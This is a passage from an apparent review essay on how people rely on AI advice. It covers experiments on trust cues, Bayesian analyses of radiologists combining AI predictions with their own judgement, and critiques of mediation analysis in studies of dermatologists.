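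Another of their experiments measured reliance by letting 52 people switch their choices after seeing advice said to come from a person or an algorithm. They switched more often when they were told the advice came from the algorithm, and afterwards they rated the algorithm as more competent and trustworthy. These ratings suggest that their beliefs had changed, but the ratings aren't estimates of how often each adviser was right, so we can't tell whether the extra switching was in proportion to the extra confidence.

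Colombatto and Fleming also tested whether believing that an algorithm is more accurate can make it seem more confident. Participants watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and saw after each choice whether it was correct. In the next phase, both algorithms were right 65% of the time, but participants got no feedback. They still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident, at 59 versus 55. Their error was reasonable, since the experimenters had given them no reason to think that either algorithm had changed.

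Earlier work found that explanations increased reliance on language models and expressions of uncertainty reduced it, according to Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. How much either one helps depends on how closely it tracks accuracy. If a chatbot expresses doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong, users can learn which answers to reject, but if it attaches the same warning to every answer, they can only follow its advice less often. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier research that explanations can make people accept advice whether or not it is correct.

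Chen and colleagues directly tested the effect of self-contradiction in explanations. They gave 604 people eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them responses from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of the responses were right and half contradicted themselves, with contradictions equally likely in right and wrong responses. For example, one response said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the area had banned diving.

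Participants gave the same answer as Theta 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% when it wasn't. They did not follow its right answers more often than its wrong ones. Consistent responses were no more likely to be right in this experiment, so paying attention to consistency could not have improved participants' results. Outside the laboratory, though, people have good reason to doubt a source that contradicts itself.

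Perceived accuracy can depend on what the user does. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had some participants correct the boxes that a system drew around objects in images, while others only marked its classifications as right or wrong. The system was equally accurate for both groups, but those who corrected the boxes thought it less accurate and trusted it less. Telling people that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference. When the task was to choose the words that best indicated a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion, correcting the system did not lower its perceived accuracy or people's trust in it.

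### What people hear about AI

A second group of experiments tests whether people follow a chatbot more if they think it has a mind. Chen and colleagues showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, while a fourth group watched no video. In their first study, with 470 people, those who had seen the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models (an average of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for the others) but did not trust the models' answers more. Trust was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31).

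In Chen and colleagues' second study, 604 participants watched one of the same videos or none, and then answered the factual questions with Theta's responses in front of them. The choice of video made no significant difference to their overall reliance. They agreed with Theta's answers 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% without a video. The machine video did make people less likely to accept self-contradictory responses (57%, compared with 62% across all groups). The companion video again raised beliefs about mental capacities, so people can come to think that a chatbot has more of a mind without relying more on its factual answers.

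*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports the reverse pattern. An AI that adapted its help to the user's context changed people's decisions, and their average rating of how much it had influenced them rose from 4.46 to 5.20. Seven other measures of what they thought of the AI showed no significant change. Advice can therefore influence people without improving their opinion of its source. This needn't be a bias, because advice tailored to a person's circumstances may be more relevant to their decision.

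### Adapting to the user's trust

If trust makes people follow advice too readily or too reluctantly, a system might be able to compensate. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answers were right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

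The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. Trust therefore seems to have affected how willing they were to switch to the AI's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong.

These figures alone don't show that trust was the cause. A doctor who often sees the AI outperform her has reason to trust it, but may also be less able to spot its mistakes. However, the AI that advised the doctors stated its confidence accurately, so diagnoses it gave with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. A doctor who had learned this could have compared the AI's confidence with her own, and her general level of trust should have mattered little.

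Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI respond to the ratings, giving reasons for its answer when a user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced overreliance and underreliance together by up to 38%, and improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 20%. Forcing users to pause when their trust was high also reduced overreliance, but not underreliance.

The explanations could have helped by telling people something about the problem, so the improvement alone doesn't show that misplaced trust caused the errors. The pauses are more revealing because they added no information about the problem or the AI's accuracy. If people accept fewer wrong answers merely because they have to wait, they could have rejected some of those answers without the wait. This points to the action link and suggests that people follow wrong advice partly because they don't stop to check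 it.

Such a system would be hard to build now. Srinivasan and Thomason had to keep asking users how much they trusted the AI, because the methods they tried for inferring trust from behaviour weren't accurate enough. A real product would also have to identify which users trusted it too much, and a high trust rating wouldn't be enough to show that, because the trust could be well deserved.

### Weighing reliability against other cues

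Most of these experiments change one thing at a time, so they can't show how much it matters compared with reliability. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) randomly varied several things together: an AI's performance, its training data, who had vetted it, and whether a clinician was present. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and that the AI would make an initial diagnosis from a photograph. Respondents chose one visit from each of six pairs and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

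| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 points |
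| Representative training data | No information about the data | 11.9 points |
| Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Not approved | 11.1 points |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic | Not certified | 11.1 points |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | 7.8 points |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, and participants' trust ratings followed much the same pattern as their choices. This is good evidence that people care about reliability when someone tells them about it. But the ranking depends on the survey's performance range, which began with an AI worse than a general practitioner. Improving an AI from matching a general practitioner to being better than a specialist adds 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than the 18.4 points for having a clinician in the room and only slightly more than the 11.1 points for FDA approval.

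The choices were also hypothetical, and patients in real clinics seldom learn how accurate an AI is. Without that information, they can't weigh accuracy as heavily as they did in the survey, and they may decide based on the other cues.

### Task, stakes and expertise

The same change can have different effects on different tasks. Participants in Colombatto and Fleming's experiments thought an AI was more confident than a person when it looked for patterns or compared the populations of countries, but not overall when it judged the emotions on people's faces. This result and the sarcasm result in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study suggest that people expect different things of AI on different tasks. A general liking or dislike of machines would not explain why the effect differs between tasks.

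Reliability hardly applies to some questions. Park and colleagues gave 121 people everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or spend more time with their children, and showed them replies from three AI advisers. One adviser shared the values that a participant had ranked higher but recommended the option that seemed to conflict with them. When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose this one most often (40% of the time). If a dilemma has no correct answer, people can't choose an adviser for being right more often. They may instead want one that understands what they care about and still gives them something to think about.

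Park and colleagues also found that people became more cautious as the AI got more control. People chose to have no adviser 12% of the time when the AI would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. Such caution can be reasonable even if people think the AI is equally reliable in both roles, because they can reject bad advice but may be unable to undo a bad action.

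High stakes could also make people insist on a human. According to *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care*, Longoni and Bonezzi found that 26% of people signed up for a diagnosis by an AI, compared with 40% for one by a human provider. Most preferred the human even when this meant a higher risk of misdiagnosis. If they believed the stated risk, perceived reliability can't explain their preference. They may have doubted that the figures applied to them, or wanted a person who could answer questions and take responsibility.

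Expertise can remove the effect of labelling advice as "AI" or "human". When Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists whether to biopsy skin lesions, the dermatologists changed their answers in 29.7% of cases when the advice was labelled "AI" and 29.8% when it was labelled "human". Accuracy rose by about six points with either label. More experienced dermatologists changed their answers less often, which would be sensible if they were also more accurate. However, the sample was small and the human adviser was anonymous. A trusted colleague might have had more influence than a stranger. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites a review by Jussupow and colleagues in which aversion to algorithms was strongest when the alternative was an expert or someone close to the user.

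### When a cue is evidence

People who prefer a certified AI to an uncertified one in an experiment aren't necessarily biased, even if the two are equally accurate. Certification may well be a sign of quality outside the experiment. They would be wrong about this particular AI because the experimenter had made certification unrelated to accuracy.

A cue should matter less, however, once people have better evidence of the same thing. Suppose a doctor expects certified software to be right in 85% of cases and uncertified software in 75%, and each expectation is worth 20 cases of experience. She then sees one product of each kind get 144 out of 180 cases right, which is 80%. If she adds these cases to her earlier tally, her estimates become

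certified: (17 + 144) / 200 = 80.5%

uncertified: (15 + 144) / 200 = 79.5%

The gap has shrunk from ten points to one. If certification still influenced her as much as it did at the start, and she had no other reason to value it, that would be a bias.

The people who imagined having a rash had only a brief statement about performance, not a record of 180 cases. If they doubted the statement, FDA approval gave them some reason to believe it. They may also have valued approval because it made someone accountable. Bracic and colleagues asked how much respondents would trust each diagnosis but not how often they expected it to be right, so we can't tell whether 11.1 points was too much.

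The weight respondents gave to some other cues is easier to question. Local certification had the smallest effect, even though a review by the local hospital can show whether the AI works on that hospital's own patients and national approval may not. Respondents may have undervalued local review or doubted that a local hospital had the resources to do it thoroughly. They may also have overestimated how much a clinician's presence protects them. In the pilot study, for example, general practitioners seldom rejected the AI's wrong advice.

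The effect of correcting boxes around objects is more plausibly a bias, because correcting a system doesn't make it less accurate. It may make people look more closely at the system's errors, which should bring their estimates of its accuracy closer to the truth. But in an earlier study by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who gave such feedback underestimated the system's accuracy.

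## Experiments that compare people's beliefs about AI with a Bayesian standard

Few of the experiments so far recorded how likely people thought the AI's advice was to be right. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether people misjudged the AI (a failure at the belief link) or acted against their own judgement of it (a failure at the action link).

Reliance loss and discrimination loss compare people's decisions with the best available ones. The experiments in this section test whether people's beliefs were reasonable by comparing their stated probabilities with the ones they would have reached by Bayes' rule. To do this, researchers need to know what evidence each person had, which is hard to determine.

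### Radiologists with and without an AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions, and whether they saw the patient's history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

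The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and based its predictions on the image alone. It gave a probability for each abnormality. The radiologists gave theirs on a slider, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues counted an abnormality as present if five experienced chest radiologists, who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history, put its probability above 50% on average. The main results are for two broad categories: cloudy patches in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

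By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4.0%, so the radiologists could make use of information that the AI lacked.

The average combines gains and losses in accuracy. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of an abnormality was low, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The predictions also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

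A Bayesian who understood the AI would not have done worse in any of these groups, because she would have given its prediction little weight when it contained little information. So the radiologists either didn't update by Bayes' rule or had mistaken beliefs about the AI.

### Counting the same evidence twice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own opinion. The model uses odds. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, and evidence multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common that evidence is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

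log odds with the AI = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + *d* × log odds without the AI

For a Bayesian, *b* and *d* are both 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist underweights the AI's evidence relative to her own, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. If *b* is larger than *d*, she overweights it, which they call automation bias.

The radiologist can also miscalculate the likelihood ratio. She and the AI look at the same X-ray, so the AI's assessment partly repeats what she already knows. *Correlation neglect* is the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence.

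Suppose, for example, that 20% of patients have an abnormality, and that a radiologist and an AI each flag 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. Both respond to the same shadows on the scans, so they often flag the same patients.

| Who flags the X-ray | Out of 100 patients with the abnormality | Out of 100 patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 14 |
| Only the radiologist | 10 | 6 |
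| Only the AI | 10 | 6 |
| Neither | 10 | 74 |

The odds that the patient has the abnormality start at 1 to 4, or 20%. The radiologist sees a shadow and flags the X-ray. Her flags are four times as common among patients with the abnormality as among those without it (80 against 20), so the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. Then she learns that the AI has flagged the same X-ray. The AI's flags are also four times as common among patients with the abnormality. If she treats its flag as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 4 to 1, or 80%.

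The table gives a much lower figure. A flag from both is only five times as common among patients with the abnormality as among those without it (70 against 14), so the odds should be 5 to 4, a probability of 56%. The AI's agreement should have raised her estimate by six points, but she raised it by 30 because she counted the shadow twice, once when she saw it and again when the AI responded to it.

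### What the radiologists did

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the model from the 68 radiologists who read the same X-rays both with and without the AI. For some of them, the sessions were at least two weeks apart to make them less likely to remember their earlier answers. In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they already knew, with *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. They gave the AI's evidence about 30% as much weight as their own.

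Versions of the model in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted much worse. In one of them, *b* was 0.53 and *d* was 1.02. The radiologists therefore seem to have underweighted the AI whichever version is right, but by how much depends on the version. Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this comparison in advance.

People can both give the AI too little weight and count its evidence twice. In the example, these two errors partly cancel when the AI agrees with the radiologist. If she gives its flag a weight of 0.26, she multiplies the odds by about 1.4 instead of four and ends at 59%, close to the correct 56%. When she flags an X-ray and the AI does not, her estimate should fall from 50% to 29%, because this happens with 10 of 100 patients who have the abnormality and 6 of 100 who do not. With a weight of 0.26, it falls only to 41%. So she moves slightly too far when the AI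 agrees with her and not nearly far enough when it disagrees, even though its disagreement is much stronger evidence.

Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI made some readings worse. A radiologist who only underweighted the AI's prediction would still move her estimate in the right direction, which is better than not moving it at all. But if she ignores the overlap between the AI's information and her own, she can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose that 20% of patients have an abnormality and the AI gives a particular patient a 30% probability. On its own, that prediction suggests a higher risk than average. But if the radiologist has noticed a shadow for which the AI would normally give 60%, then 30% is reassuring, and she should lower her estimate. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists tended to give higher probabilities with it than without it,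 although by the Bayesian benchmark they should have given lower ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what would happen to someone who ignored the overlap, then checked how the AI had actually affected accuracy. They measured error as the distance between the stated probability and the right answer (0 or 1). The average error across the whole experiment was 0.22.

| Someone who ignored the overlap would move | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
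|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and no further than she should | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| In the right direction, but further than she should | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The AI helped in the first group and hurt in the other two, as correlation neglect predicts. Weighted by each group's share, the three effects add up to almost zero, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference on average.

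### When an accurate AI is a poor adviser

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out in theory when correlation neglect makes an AI's advice harmful. They divide the effect of advice into the value it would add to the person's own knowledge if she used it as well as possible, and what she loses by using it badly. Advice does harm when the loss is larger than the gain.

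The value an AI adds can be very different from its accuracy. A highly accurate AI may add nothing if it detects only what a radiologist already sees, while a less accurate one that uses other evidence might help her more. The same person can therefore have good reason to rely on two equally reliable systems to different degrees, so doing so isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

The key quantity in Amin and colleagues' model is the *overlap*, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. They assume that the person ignores this overlap.

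- If the overlap is low, even a weak AI improves her decisions.
- If it is intermediate, a weak AI makes her decisions worse and a sufficiently capable one makes them better.
- If it is high, she should never decide with the AI's help. While the AI is weak, she does best alone, and once it is good enough, it does best without her.

In all three cases, an AI that keeps improving eventually does better alone than with a person who keeps making the same mistake. Agarwal and colleagues similarly concluded from their data that, given how the radiologists used the predictions, the best policy left most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see its prediction.

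The February version of the theory includes no estimate of how common correlation neglect is. According to Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), the researchers have since applied the theory to people's answers to questions about physics, mathematics and moral dilemmas. Adjusting how much people trusted the AI raised the joint performance of people and AI by 2.6 percentage points, and people tended to use the AI too little when it could have helped them. This underuse would be consistent with the low weight radiologists gave the AI's evidence.

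### Beliefs about one AI across three tasks

The radiologists gave probabilities for the patient's condition, whereas Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked people directly how likely the AI was to be right. Their 240 participants each answered ten questions in each of three tasks. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants did the tasks in different orders.

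For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next question right. They could earn a performance bonus of up to £3.

People can reasonably differ in how fast they change their minds, because some start with firmer expectations than others. Biswas and colleagues therefore gave each participant a personal benchmark. Before each task, they asked what the participant would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 80% and says that one error would lower her to 73% is giving her initial expectation as much weight as ten observed answers. Bayes' rule then determines how much each later answer should change her belief.

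Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only 52% as far as their benchmarks required. The person in the example would lower their estimate to about 76% after an error, instead of 73%. The 52% figure combines reactions to right and wrong answers, so although it seems to count against algorithm aversion, it doesn't rule out a stronger reaction to errors.

The shortfall may also be smaller than it looks. The benchmark depends on answers to hypothetical questions, and people may overstate how much one result would change their minds. Careless answers would also make the shortfall look larger, because random errors in a benchmark weaken its apparent relation to behaviour. Many answers were unusable, and the 52% comes from fewer than half of the trials. With looser rules for including answers, the figure was 47% to 49%.

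Participants also seemed to carry their beliefs from one task to the next. Those whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because they think a rational person would start afresh with each new task.

Differences between people probably explain part of the pattern. Someone who is optimistic about AI will give high estimates in every task, even if the first task doesn't influence the second. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points for every 10 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. That figure may be too low, because each participant moved between tasks only twice, and this kind of comparison tends to understate carry-over with so few observations per person.

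The order of the tasks provides better evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. Experience with the AI in one task carried over only slightly to the next. For every 10 points of additional AI accuracy in the previous task, participants began the next one with an estimate 0.9 points higher. Someone who had just seen the AI get 90% right would therefore start with an estimate about 5 points higher than someone who had seen it get 30% right.

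A modest carry-over may also be reasonable. Participants knew they were dealing with the same AI but did not know how its accuracy on grammar related to its accuracy on pictures, so a poor record on one task was some evidence that the whole system was poor. Only someone who knew that the tasks were unrelated, as the researchers did, would be right to start afresh.

### How closely people acted on their beliefs

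If a participant believed that the AI was 10 points more accurate, the odds that she would let it answer rose by about 20%. Someone who had been equally likely to answer herself or hand the question over would then hand it over about 55% of the time. Among people with the same belief about the AI, 10 points more confidence in their own ability lowered the odds of handing a question over by about 14%.

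This relation is looser than the decision rule predicts. If people simply chose whichever of the two they thought more likely to be right, a small change in belief would often reverse the choice when the two seemed about equally likely to be right, and the choice would be nearly certain when one seemed much more likely. But the ratings don't capture everything that people knew. A participant might rate her grammar as poor in general and still be sure about a particular sentence.

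Even when people stated the same belief about the AI, the odds of letting it answer were about three times as high for pictures as for grammar. People may have felt surer of their grammar, or found some tasks more tedious than others. The comparison does not adjust for self-confidence, so we can't tell which.

Participants who were more inclined to trust automation in general also let the AI answer more often than others who gave the same estimate of its accuracy. One extra point on a five-point trust scale raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about a third. The psychological account predicts this kind of effect at the action link, but the evidence is weak because people's estimates are imprecise. If two people both say 70% but one is really more optimistic, their trust scores may reflect that difference in belief. This analysis did not adjust for self-confidence either.

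### What the benchmark leaves out

A Bayesian benchmark is only as good as the analyst's knowledge of what people knew and wanted. A radiologist who noticed something the analyst has no record of may be right to give the AI less weight than the benchmark does.

Agarwal and colleagues could not observe what the radiologists saw in an X-ray, so they used the probabilities each radiologist gave without the AI, including those for the patient's other possible abnormalities. They assumed that these probabilities capture any overlap between the radiologist's information and the AI's, but this may not be true. For example, two radiologists might both say 30%, one because of a faint shadow that the AI also detects and the other because of the patient's worrying medical history. The AI's prediction should influence the second radiologist more, but the benchmark will treat them the same if their other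 probabilities are also alike.

Radiologists also don't read an X-ray in quite the same way twice, which can make it seem that they gave their own opinion too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues corrected for this by using other radiologists' readings of the same case. Neither problem affects the finding that using the AI made radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain, because that finding comes from comparing readings with and without the AI and doesn't depend on the Bayesian model.

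Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against experts' opinions, so if the AI detected real abnormalities that experts tend to miss, radiologists who followed it would seem to make mistakes. The results held when they changed the cut-off for calling an abnormality present, left out doubtful cases, or used the other participants' opinions instead of the experts'. But all of these standards rely on radiologists' opinions, so none of them would detect an error that most radiologists share.

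The benchmark can also be wrong about what people want. Fear of a lawsuit over a missed cancer should affect a radiologist's recommendation but not her estimate of how likely an abnormality is, so it helps that the researchers asked for both. They estimated from the recommendations that the typical radiologist considered a false alarm about half as bad as a miss. This preference might explain some extra follow-ups, but the radiologists' probability estimates also became less accurate when the AI was uncertain.

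Fear of liability could still affect the probabilities themselves if radiologists were reluctant to record a lower figure than the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, in which radiologists report either their own probability or the AI's, whichever is higher. Radiologists following this rule would never lower their estimates after seeing the AI's, but those in the study did so when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. The model with the two errors also fitted their answers better.

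The effort of combining two opinions properly might also excuse departures from the Bayesian standard. If radiologists had used the AI to save effort, they might have finished sooner, but they took 4% longer with it. The researchers also offered a randomly chosen group a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, which did not significantly change the AI's effects. The radiologists may still have lacked the patience for careful reasoning about probabilities, and one modest bonus might not change that. Effort could matter more in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, where letting the AI plan a trip saves some work. A participant might reasonably accept a slightly lower chance of a bonus in return. The paper's analysis of who let the AI answer doesn't account for the work saved.

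The strongest objection to the radiology experiment is that its benchmark uses much more information about the AI than the radiologists could have had. It uses thousands of readings to estimate how far the AI's predictions overlap with each radiologist's opinion. The radiologists had instructions, figures on the AI's performance and 50 examples of X-rays with its output. Like the people who expected a chatbot to know about films, they may have reasoned well from mistaken assumptions. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the radiologists failed to apply Bayes' rule or applied it to mistaken beliefs about the AI.

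The radiologists' ignorance excuses some of their errors more than others. General distrust probably doesn't explain why they underweighted the AI, because only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. The researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray, which they could also see. They couldn't have known how much the AI's information overlapped with their own, but they had good reason to expect some overlap, and they answered as if there were none.

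## Questionnaire studies and mediation analysis

Researchers can randomly assign which AI a doctor sees, but not how experienced or trusting she is. Instead, they measure such characteristics with questionnaires and check whether people who score higher rely on AI more. Even a clear correlation doesn't show how a characteristic affects reliance. A trusting doctor might follow the AI because she expects it to be right, or because she checks it less carefully. Many researchers therefore add a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable, such as trust.

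### How mediation analysis works

According to *A cautionary note on the power of the test*, a mediation analysis tests both whether the cause changes the mediator and whether the mediator changes the outcome. Suppose a hospital shows a randomly chosen half of its doctors a quality certificate for its diagnostic software. It then measures how much each doctor trusts the software, on a five-point scale, and how often each doctor follows its advice.

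- *Path a* is the effect of the cause on the mediator. If the certificate raises trust by half a point, *a* is 0.5.
- *Path b* is the effect of the mediator on the outcome with the cause held constant. Suppose that, among doctors who saw the certificate and also among those who didn't, each extra point of trust goes with following the advice 10 percentage points more often. Then *b* is 10.
- The *indirect effect* is *a* × *b*, here 5 percentage points.
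- The *direct effect* is what remains of the total. If the certificate raises reliance by 7 points altogether, the direct effect is 2.

Researchers usually speak of full mediation if no significant direct effect remains, and of partial mediation if one does.

If the cause is the software's actual accuracy and the mediator is the doctor's belief about it, path *a* is the belief link and path *b* is the action link. Researchers could then use mediation analysis to find where reliance departs from reliability, if they could estimate both paths correctly.

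### What the calculation assumes

Path *b* is the weak point because comparing more and less trusting doctors shows the effect of trust only if nothing unmeasured influences both their trust and their reliance. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains that this assumption usually fails because researchers don't randomly assign the mediator, which here is trust.

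*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* lists four assumptions that mediation analysis needs. Randomly assigning the cause guarantees only two of them, that nothing unmeasured influences both the cause and the outcome, and that nothing unmeasured influences both the cause and the mediator. The other two are that nothing unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome, and that the cause doesn't affect anything that influences both the mediator and the outcome.

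Mediation analysis can find effects that don't exist. Suppose that neither the certificate nor trust has any effect on what doctors do. Half of the doctors are sure of their own judgement. They rate their trust in the software at 3 and follow it 10% of the time. The other half doubt themselves, so they rate their trust at 4 and follow the software 20% of the time. Seeing the certificate raises a doctor's trust rating by half a point but doesn't change what the doctor does. Whether or not they saw the certificate, doctors who rate their trust one point higher follow the software 10 percentage points more often. The analysis would therefore find an indirect effect of 5 points and a direct effect of −5 points, which add up to zero. Neither effect is real, because self-doubt explains the whole link between trust and reliance.

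If the cause is a personality trait instead of a certificate, path *a* is doubtful too. A doctor who trusts technology in general may also be younger than her colleagues, or may have had better luck with software. Self-reported trust adds another problem, because when people report their trust after the task, their decisions may have influenced their trust rather than the other way around.

A user's belief about how accurate the AI is influences both trust and reliance. A doctor who thinks the software is better than she is will probably trust it more and follow its advice more often, and the reliability account predicts both. Unless researchers measure that belief separately, an effect "through trust" doesn't support either account over the other.

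### The dermatologists

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists had 15.5 years of experience on average, and most came through the mailing list of a German professional association. For each image, they gave a rating on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's rating on the same scale, and could then change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on five randomly chosen images. The dermatologists did not learn which AI ratings were wrong until after the last image.

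The advice raised the doctors' accuracy by only about one percentage point, from 64% to 65%. The AI was right on 79% of the images, so a doctor who had always copied it would have gained about 15 points. The doctors corrected themselves in 10.04% of the cases where they were initially wrong and the AI was right (their relative AI reliance). They kept their answer in 85.6% of the cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong (their relative self-reliance).

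The scoring exaggerates the AI's lead somewhat. Küper and colleagues counted ratings of 1 to 40 as "benign", 61 to 100 as "malignant", and anything in between as an error. An undecided doctor therefore got no credit, whereas the AI's ratings always lay 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale, so they never fell in the middle range. Still, the AI's advice should have helped the doctors more than it did. They may have doubted the 80% figure, or thought they were right more often than that. Küper and colleagues did not ask how often the doctors expected the AI, or themselves, to be right, so we can't tell whether they misjudged the AI or their own skill.

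The same cut-offs make it hard to judge how well the doctors told good advice from bad. A doctor who rated a melanoma at 65 would lose her correct answer by moving five points towards wrong advice, while one who rated it at 35 would have to move 26 points towards right advice to gain one. So although the doctors gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 14.4% of cases, more often than they corrected a wrong one, this doesn't necessarily mean they selected poorly. The distance they moved is a fairer measure. On average they moved about a tenth of the way to the AI's rating, and slightly but significantly further when it was right.

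### Traits, trust and acceptance

The doctors also filled in questionnaires about their trust in the AI and about several personal characteristics. Küper and colleagues had planned to analyse all the characteristics in a single model, but it fitted the data badly, so they ran a separate mediation analysis for each.

*Propensity to trust technology* is a person's lasting tendency to trust technology in general. It seemed to affect reliance entirely through trust in this AI. The indirect effect was 0.024 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.042), so each extra point on the five-point propensity scale went with moving a further 2.4% of the way towards the AI's rating. For a doctor at 20 who saw a rating of 80, that is about one and a half points on the slider.

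The table gives the indirect effects on the doctors' two reliance rates, in percentage points for each extra point on the questionnaire's scale or each extra year of experience. The 95% intervals are in brackets, and an effect was not significant if its interval includes zero.

| Characteristic | Through trust, on relative AI reliance | Through trust, on relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust technology | +2.5 (0.9 to 4.4) | −3.0 (−5.6 to −0.7) |
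| Years of experience in dermatology | −0.1 (−0.2 to −0.1) | +0.1 (0.1 to 0.3) |
| Enjoyment of exploring technology | +0.3 (−0.4 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.4 to 0.5) |
| Sense of control over technology | +0.2 (−0.6 to 1.2) | −0.3 (−1.6 to 0.8) |
| Need for cognition | −0.3 (−1.4 to 0.6) | +0.4 (−0.9 to 1.9) |

Trust raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. People with more trust were more willing to accept advice but no better at choosing which advice to accept. Similarly, in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors who trusted the AI more accepted more right advice and more wrong advice. This fits Raees and Papangelis's view that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

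Trust also explains less than Küper and colleagues say. They report that it accounted for 24.1% of the variation in relative AI reliance and 21% of the variation in relative self-reliance, but their test statistics (*F* = 13.9 and 10.2, on 1 and 222 degrees of freedom) imply about 5.9% and 4.4%. They seem to have reported the correlations, 0.24 and 0.21, without squaring them. They probably made a similar mistake when they reported an enormous effect size, Cohen's *d* of 4.5, for the tiny gain in accuracy. The 4.5 is the standard deviation of the gain in percentage points, and the *t* value implies an effect size of about 0.2.

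A correlation of 0.24 is small enough that something unmeasured could plausibly account for it. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a scoping review, suggests sensitivity analyses to assess how much an unmeasured influence could matter. In the simplest analysis of this kind, an influence that correlated at 0.5 with both trust and relative AI reliance would produce a correlation of 0.25 between them (0.5 × 0.5), even if trust had no effect. The doctors' opinion of the AI's accuracy could easily be such an influence. The trust questionnaire also asked about the AI the doctors had just used, so they apparently answered it after making their decisions.

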